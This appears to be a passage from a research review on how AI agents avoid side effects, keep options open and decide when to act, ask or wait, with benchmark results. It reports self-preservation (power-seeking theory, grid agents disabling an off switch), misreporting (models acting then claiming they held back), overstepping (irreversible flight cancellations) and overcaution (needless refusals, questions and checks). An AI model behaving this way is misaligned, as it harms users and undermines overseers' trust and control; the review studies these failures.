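Side effects matter partly because someone may want the agent to do another task in the same place. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) therefore rewards the agent for being able to complete a randomly chosen next task.

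By itself, this reward makes the agent take the customer's sushi, which a future task might need. The researchers prevent that with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. In a predictable world, the credit for a future task is

min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

where n is the number of steps the real agent would need and m the number the reference agent would need. If the customer eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can't do any task that requires it, so the real agent earns nothing by saving it. The researchers prove that interfering never increases this reward in a predictable world, but they leave worlds with chance events to future work.

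The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In the coin task, the agent has to get past two boxes that it can easily trap against walls.

| Extra reward for | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
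| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

With three coins and three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the neural network still allowed about one side effect per episode. A real computer system has far more states.

In a predictable world, this reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, so the proposal mainly explains why the older penalty makes sense. Krakovna and colleagues prefer that baseline to the stepwise one because of an example in which an agent opens a door to leave for a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the broken vase becomes the default once the door is open, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

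But the inaction baseline also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt, and none of the later grids tests for this. In both cases the agent undoes an effect of its own action. The formula contains no information about which effects the user wanted, so it can't encourage one kind of undoing and discourage the other.

### Learning what the agent can undo

An agent can also learn from experience which actions it can reverse. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the environment to its starting state. Before each forward action, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover from that action. If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.

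In a small grid, raising the required score from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the agent eventually did as well as one trained normally, with half as many manual resets. But the reset policy learns partly by failing, and early in training it may allow actions it can't undo, a risk that is acceptable in a simulator but not on a live database.

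*There Is No Turning Back* estimates reversibility from the order of events. Its method, as described in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), trains a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. If whole vases regularly come before broken ones in the agent's records, breaking a vase probably can't be undone. But the records cover only what the agent has tried, so an agent that has never cancelled a booking may wrongly learn that bookings are final.

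*Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the classifier uses a fixed time window, so it can miss recoveries that take longer, and that it must use one threshold for every kind of action. The paper's method combines a running estimate of reversibility with an explicit rollback.

### Attempts with language models

These grid experiments are old by AI standards and assume that a program can list the states or learn them by repeated trial. Language models that use tools can usually do neither, so systems such as Waghmare and Sufi's classify tools by reversibility instead.

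The closest adaptation of attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the form of the penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other models, which act as overseers:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. The agent picks the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times the penalty. The weight then changes according to what happened:

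new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of violations the developer will accept and η is the step size. If both are 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a clean action lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level with one violation in every ten actions.

Overman and Bayati tested this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them on criteria such as harm and honesty. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

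| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Rewards varied a lot between runs, but the 15% target seems to have removed many violations without lowering the score. In a separate coding test, violations also stayed near the targets, though the agent solved fewer problems than without oversight.

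However, the overseers score how acceptable an action is, not how many options remain after it. The penalty also counts differences in both directions, so it applies even to actions the overseers rate as better than the default. And λ started at zero in the game and rose only after violations, whereas a database agent's first violation might be the deletion itself. Overman and Bayati accept that the method doesn't suit very rare catastrophes.

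*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses reachability for nearly the opposite purpose, which is to bound, from logged data, the chance that an agent triggers an irreversible action before the task ends. The bound is meant to hold even after a change of model, which is useful when developers replace models every few months.

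Training has received less attention than evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). None of the small agents trained in that study learned to ask which contact was meant when an instruction could refer to more than one. Zhang notes that recent evaluations focus on calls that change something and treat a needless read as wasted effort at worst. But some reads in Zhang's stories lock a fact, and a penalty for lost options could in principle cover them.

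### Whose options the agent keeps open

Suppose the database agent locks the owner out of the new server and keeps the key. The agent can undo this at any time, so relative reachability measures almost no loss, but the owner has lost nearly all her options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out more generally that attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks reward protect the agent's own options.

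An agent may have reason to protect its own options even without such a reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − r(s)]

V(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, r(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent is permanently shut down has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3. These are the same n/(n + 1) averages as in the grid with the vase.

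Their main result rests on a symmetry. Suppose an agent will spend the rest of time in one of three states, one of which is shutdown. Turning left leads to shutdown, and turning right lets it choose between the other two. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the states in six ways, and turning left is best in only two of them. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, turning left would be best in only 1% of assignments. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus something extra, that choice is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states. The same reasoning suggests that leaving the vase whole is better for most goals.

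The theorem has several restrictions, most of which its authors acknowledge:

- It covers finite environments that the agent observes fully, and agents that act optimally. Trained agents seldom do.
- The shutdown result concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. An agent that finishes a task and stops may have little reason to avoid shutdown.
- "Most" means a count of rearranged rewards, all weighted equally. Developers don't pick rewards at random, although they may still find it hard to write one that avoids the problem.
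- An agent that keeps its own options open doesn't necessarily take options away from people, and Turner and colleagues had no formal account of when it would.

The result is therefore a reason to test agents for this behaviour, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a particular language model is to resist shutdown.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) brings these results together with attainable utility preservation, which penalises gains in ability as well as losses. In one of the 2019 grids, a switch turns the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, because staying on doesn't reduce their options. An agent penalised for changes in both directions left the switch alone, provided it could simulate several steps ahead. Without that ability, it did so only when λ was above 1, which also stopped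 it from finishing tasks in the other grids. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making useful changes.

Some researchers try to preserve people's options directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines many people's options, based on a model of how they behave. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes a more practical approach, training coding assistants to write only as far as the text is predictable and leave the rest to the programmer.

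The method picks the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop. The programmer gets the routine code, and the assistant doesn't have to guess what the program is for. But predictable code can still do harm, for instance if the usual next line deletes a folder.

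### Leaving the choice to a person

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study an agent that wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent can take an action worth U to her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the agent off. If she knows U and chooses well, the three options are worth

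- act: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- wait for her decision: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting can't be worse than the better of the other two, because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This is the inequality behind quasi-option value, except that the person, rather than the agent, makes the later choice. If the database's owner knows whether the copy is complete, deleting at once is worth 5 and leaving the decision to her is worth 9. The agent therefore gains 4 by not disabling its off switch, the same amount it would gain by checking the copy itself.

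She may also choose wrongly. If she does so with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 13e, so the agent does better by deleting without her approval if e is above about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is driving to preschool.

Overconfidence lowers that limit sharply. If the agent believes there is only a 0.1% chance that the copy is incomplete, it expects 9.95 from deleting at once and 9.99 − 10.03e from waiting, so it waits for the owner only if it thinks she is wrong less than 0.4% of the time. An agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting and loses something if she might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person isn't fully rational, the agent must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch enabled.

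The original analysis assumes that the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes such assumptions as unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. In this general solution, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

Waiting can also be the wrong choice for reasons outside the basic game:

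- The delay may lose more than 4.
- The agent may have another source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might then disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.
- The agent may have seen something the person hasn't, a case that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds to the model. An owner who doesn't know that the agent has compared every record may refuse a safe deletion. It would usually be better to show her the comparison than to act without her.

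Making the agent as uncertain as possible would lead it to hand over decisions it could have made well. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the agent's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in a language model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reports that several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't behave as the theory requires in shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues.

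## Testing for haste and for paralysis

Training, penalties and outside checks can make an agent slower without making it better at choosing when to act, and developers can't see the difference from a success rate. Suppose a developer tests the database agent on 100 copies, ten of them incomplete. The agent passes if it deletes the original when the copy is complete and keeps it otherwise. An agent that deletes every original without checking the copy passes 90 times. An agent that compares every copy with its original twenty times may pass all 100, though most of the comparisons were unnecessary.

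A test made up only of incomplete copies is worse, because an agent that never deletes anything gets full marks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian guarded against this by including safe tasks, which revealed Claude Opus 4.6's misplaced caution.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* goes further by testing agents on pairs of tasks, with 263 pairs across 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. The agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

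An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. One that ignores the details and acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The pairs cover eight scenarios. The last column averages the results of the 17 models in the study.

| What is wrong in the second version | When the agent can tell | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| The tools can't do the job | Before using any tool | 67% |
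| A tool fails | During the task | 56% |
| A new risk emerges | During the task | 55% |
| A necessary detail is missing | Before using any tool | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | Before using any tool | 39% |
| The stakes are too high | Before using any tool | 36% |
| The constraints conflict | Before using any tool | 33% |
| The evidence conflicts | During the task | 28% |

Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken, and worst when they had to notice that two pieces of information contradicted each other. It made little difference whether the problem was visible from the start.

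The researchers check each run in two ways. A program searches the record of tool calls for the action the agent should withhold, and a language model, GPT-5.4, judges whether the agent's final message declines the task. In the 131 pairs that ask the agent to change something, the agent passes only if both checks agree. The other 132 pairs ask for a report or an analysis, so only the message counts.

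| Model | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Passed both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Thirteen of the 17 models passed fewer than half of the pairs, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. The top two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, effectively tied, but most of Gemini's failures came from acting when it shouldn't, while Opus failed slightly more often by holding back.

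The last column is close to the product of the other two, so passing one version of a task barely predicts whether a model will pass the other. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, 0.905 × 0.654 is about 59%. Within each model, the correlation between passing the two versions averaged −0.10. The researchers conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to do tasks, and that improving task performance won't fix a failure to abstain.

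The score for acting records only whether the agent took the required actions, not how well it did the rest of the job. A model that is simply more willing to act will score higher on the version that calls for acting and lower on the version that calls for declining, whatever its ability. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved on their predecessors mainly by declining more accurately, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at declining.

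These models all predate June 2026, and later ones may do much better on some kinds of pair. In the reservation tests described earlier, the newest models almost always acted on a single record and never acted when the search reported two, though those tests covered only one kind of ambiguity.

### Cancelling the flight first

In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some models cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and told the user that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user without a flight. They could have searched for seats first, which takes one call and changes nothing. They seem to have followed the order of the words in the request, although cancelling only makes sense if there is another seat to move to.

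Seven of the 17 models cancelled a flight before reporting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A test that checked only their final messages might have passed them, since they did eventually report the problem.

Across all tasks they should have declined, agents declined properly in 59.9% of runs and went ahead in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, they withheld the action but never said so, which does no damage but leaves the user waiting. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back. This is probably the most harmful failure, because the user has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in 10.1% and 8.6% of runs on tasks that involved changing something.

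More caution in general might not have helped much. In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool result. Wang and colleagues found the same in most of their failed runs. Agents also declined about as often when the task would change something (58.5%) as when it asked only for a report (61.8%), so they don't seem to become more careful when more is at stake.

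The paired score doesn't measure delay, however. An agent that reads every record three times and then makes the right choice gets full marks, and so does one that asks the user something it could have looked up.

### Penalising needless questions and missed ones

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask too few questions or too many. It uses 300 programming and database tasks, to each of which people added three to five blockers. A blocker is a missing fact, an ambiguity or a contradiction that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing. For example, a user might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick a stop must be.

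The agent has a tool for asking a person. Behind it, a language model compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The score combines two shares:

- precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- recall = blockers resolved / all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

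An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

The pass rates below show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Had to ask | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks, all facts given | Had to ask | Ask-F1 |
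|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

(The paper's text gives the best pass rates with asking as 38% and 12%, slightly different from its own table.)

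The collapse looks dramatic partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, whereas Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

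Ask-F1 penalizes a needless question and a missed blocker equally, although they are rarely equally bad. In a task with four blockers, an agent that asks two relevant questions and stops has 100% precision and 50% recall. An agent that asks eight questions, half of them relevant, may have 50% precision and 100% recall. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but only the second can finish the task. In the programming tasks, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass rate.

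The score also ignores timing, so a question counts the same whether the agent asks it before starting or when the work is mostly done. And every task has blockers, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent would avoid asking questions when nothing is missing. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on the same idea and improved both its questions and its pass rate. An agent trained that way might learn to ask in every task.

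### Paying for checks that can't help

*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) was an early study of paralysis in coding agents. Several 2026 studies make unnecessary checking easier to identify by offering agents checks that are certain to be useless or too expensive.

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, let models answer a multiple-choice question themselves or pay for an expert's answer. A right answer earns 1 point, whoever gives it. The model should ask only if

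a − c > q

where a is the expert's stated accuracy, c is the charge and q is the model's own chance of being right. At a charge of 1.5, even a correct expert answer leaves the model with −0.5, while a wrong answer of its own leaves it with 0. Asking is therefore always a mistake, and the model doesn't need to know how confident it is to see that.

All seven open models in the main experiment still asked for help, in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. In a wider run at the same charge, 16 of 46 models asked more than half the time. The models also responded poorly to changes in the charge and the expert's accuracy. Introducing a small charge of 0.1 made four of the seven models ask 12 to 14 percentage points more often. When help was free and the expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, asking should have risen by at least 42 points, but it never rose by more than 6.

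The models could tell which of two numbers was larger at least 98.5% of the time. Given the accuracies and the charge, they chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of cases, not far above chance. When You and colleagues calculated both expected scores for them, that share rose to between 83.4% and 99.7%. In a separate test, a simple outside program that compared the expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The program did just as well using each model's average accuracy as it did using the model's confidence on the particular question, so a developer may not need a good measure of confidence to prevent this kind of waste.

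The points are artificial, and a model may have learned that people care more about right answers than about a score in a prompt. That could explain some of the asking, but it hardly explains why models would ask more often when asking loses them points.

Zhang, who wrote the time-travel stories in which looking does harm, cites a similar result by Lee and colleagues, who found that language models pay for checks that can't change their decision. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied needless tool use in six older open models. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France. The prompt didn't say that calls were expensive, so this isn't clearly a mistake. But when the prompt did say so, the models dropped needed calls as well as needless ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and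 by 42 on hard ones for each call per task that it dropped.

Telling the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool had mixed results. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 47.9% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't. Yet a simple classifier could predict from the models' internal activity whether they needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues used the classifier's prediction to write the opening sentence of each reply, which cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7%.

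### Checks that depend on accidents

An agent may make a useless check for reasons other than doubt. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, asked a DeepSeek model to open a door in a simulator and gave it a list showing which key worked. The model could also inspect a key, but Yin told it in the prompt that this would only repeat the list. In 14 of 48 runs, the model inspected the key first, and in three of those it had already named the right one.

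Yin then ran the same 48 tasks after a short exchange in which the user said that penguins are birds and the assistant said it understood. The model never inspected a key. The door opened in every run of both versions, so a success rate would have shown no difference.

The order of the tools also affected how often the model checked. With two working keys, the model inspected one in 9 of 12 runs when the inspection tool came first in the menu, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool did. In another version, it tried to inspect both keys at once in 12 of 48 runs. The software allowed only one call at a time and ended those runs, so they failed because of a useless check. All these results come from one model with its reasoning switched off, and the checks had no value by design. Still, a developer who measures how often an agent checks should vary the menu and the preceding conversation before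 drawing strong conclusions.

Questions can have a similar problem, since a fact can sound important without affecting the plan. In a transport task from *From Questions to Decisions*, one vehicle has to return by 10:00, which changes the best routes. Another has to return by 10:40, which doesn't change them. Across all the tasks, four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that only sounded important. The models were apparently guided more by how a fact sounded than by its effect on the plan.

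### Equal success for different reasons

An agent that stops at a sensible moment may not be responding to the evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight actions to answer a question with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When the tool had failed completely, the agents called its results useless at least 97% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered in one of 284 cases. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it was right 114 times.

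They then compared two remedies. In the first, they told the agent how many actions it had left and that failing to answer would count as wrong. In the second, the surrounding software blocked every action except answering after five useless results in a row.

Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step to find out what prompted the agents to answer. They took the probability of answering when every result so far had been useless, and subtracted the probability when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. The difference is positive for an agent that stops because useless results have piled up, zero for one that decides by step count alone, and negative for one that mostly answers after finding something useful.

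| Model | Success, told the limit | Success, software steps in | Difference, told the limit | Difference, software steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 32.8% | −0.10 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4% | 47.4% | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8% | 23.7% | −0.18 | +0.33 |

With eight actions, telling Llama and Qwen3-8B the limit worked about as well as stopping them with the software rule. With sixteen, the agents told the limit answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many searches on a failing tool and were no more successful, while the agents under the software rule stopped at the same point as before. Stopping on the evidence, as the rule does, doesn't guarantee a better score, since Qwen2.5-7B did better when it was only told the limit. But a developer who tested only with eight actions would not know which agents would waste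 additional actions.

### What a good test needs

In this invented example, a developer gives two agents 100 database tasks with the same payoffs as before, and the copy is incomplete in one task out of ten. An agent that waits learns whether the copy is complete. In 50 tasks, waiting subtracts 1 from the payoff, so the agent should wait. In the other 50, it subtracts 6, so the agent should delete immediately.

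Agent A always deletes at once. Agent B always waits and usually decides correctly, but in five tasks of each kind it keeps checking a complete copy until time runs out.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Decided at the right time | 50 | 45 | 100 |
| Decided too early | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Decided too late | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Never decided | 0 | 10 | 0 |
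| Average payoff when the delay subtracts 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Average payoff when the delay subtracts 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

A and B have the same success rate, but A needs a reason to look before deciding, while B needs a reason to stop looking and decide. A single timing score would hide this difference, so the test should count early, late and absent decisions separately. It should also vary the delay, because B would look better if every delay were short, and A would look better if every delay were long.

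Tests should also vary how reversible mistakes are. With the backup from the earlier example, A would be right to delete at once in every task, and an agent that understands this should change its behaviour when the backup appears. If every mistake in a test is final, nobody can tell whether the agent takes backups into account.

All of these scores require someone to work out the best policy first. The solver in *From Questions to Decisions* does part of this. For each missing fact, it finds the plan that does best in the worse of two cases, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. If the same plan is best in both cases, asking about the fact is useless. In one task, a factory mixes sweets from several syrups. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best mixture, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it. The method identifies useless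 questions, but it ignores how likely each case is and how much of a person's time a question takes, so it can't determine whether a useful question is worth asking.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* does include such costs, and scores each decision by the extra cost it can be expected to cause:

g(s, d) + Σ P(s′ | s, d) V(s′) − V(s)

Here g(s, d) is the immediate loss from decision d in situation s, P(s′ | s, d) is the chance that it leads to situation s′, and V is the lowest expected loss achievable from a given situation. A perfect decision scores zero. Later mistakes don't affect an early decision's score, because V is calculated as if all later decisions were perfect. Calculating V exactly is practical only in fairly small problems, so the tests with the clearest scores will usually be the least realistic.

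Some evidence should arrive only after the agent has started work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks but no access to the databases, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the blockers evidently became visible only once the agent began exploring the databases. In some tasks the new evidence should contradict the agent's early interpretation, to test for lock-in. In others nothing new should appear, so that an agent can't do well by always stopping halfway to ask.

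The prompt also shouldn't reveal whether information is missing. One prompt in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) states that the initial facts are insufficient and that the model must ask questions. That fairly tests which questions a model picks, but not whether it would have noticed that facts were missing.

The test also shouldn't give the agent too much help after a mistake. In *From Questions to Decisions*, the four models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts. An agent could revise a rejected plan twice, and after revisions the models' results were similar, regardless of how well they had asked questions. The researchers therefore score the first plan separately. They also had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, these people left out the fact needed to correct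 it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An agent that relies on being corrected will therefore look better in the simulation than with real people.
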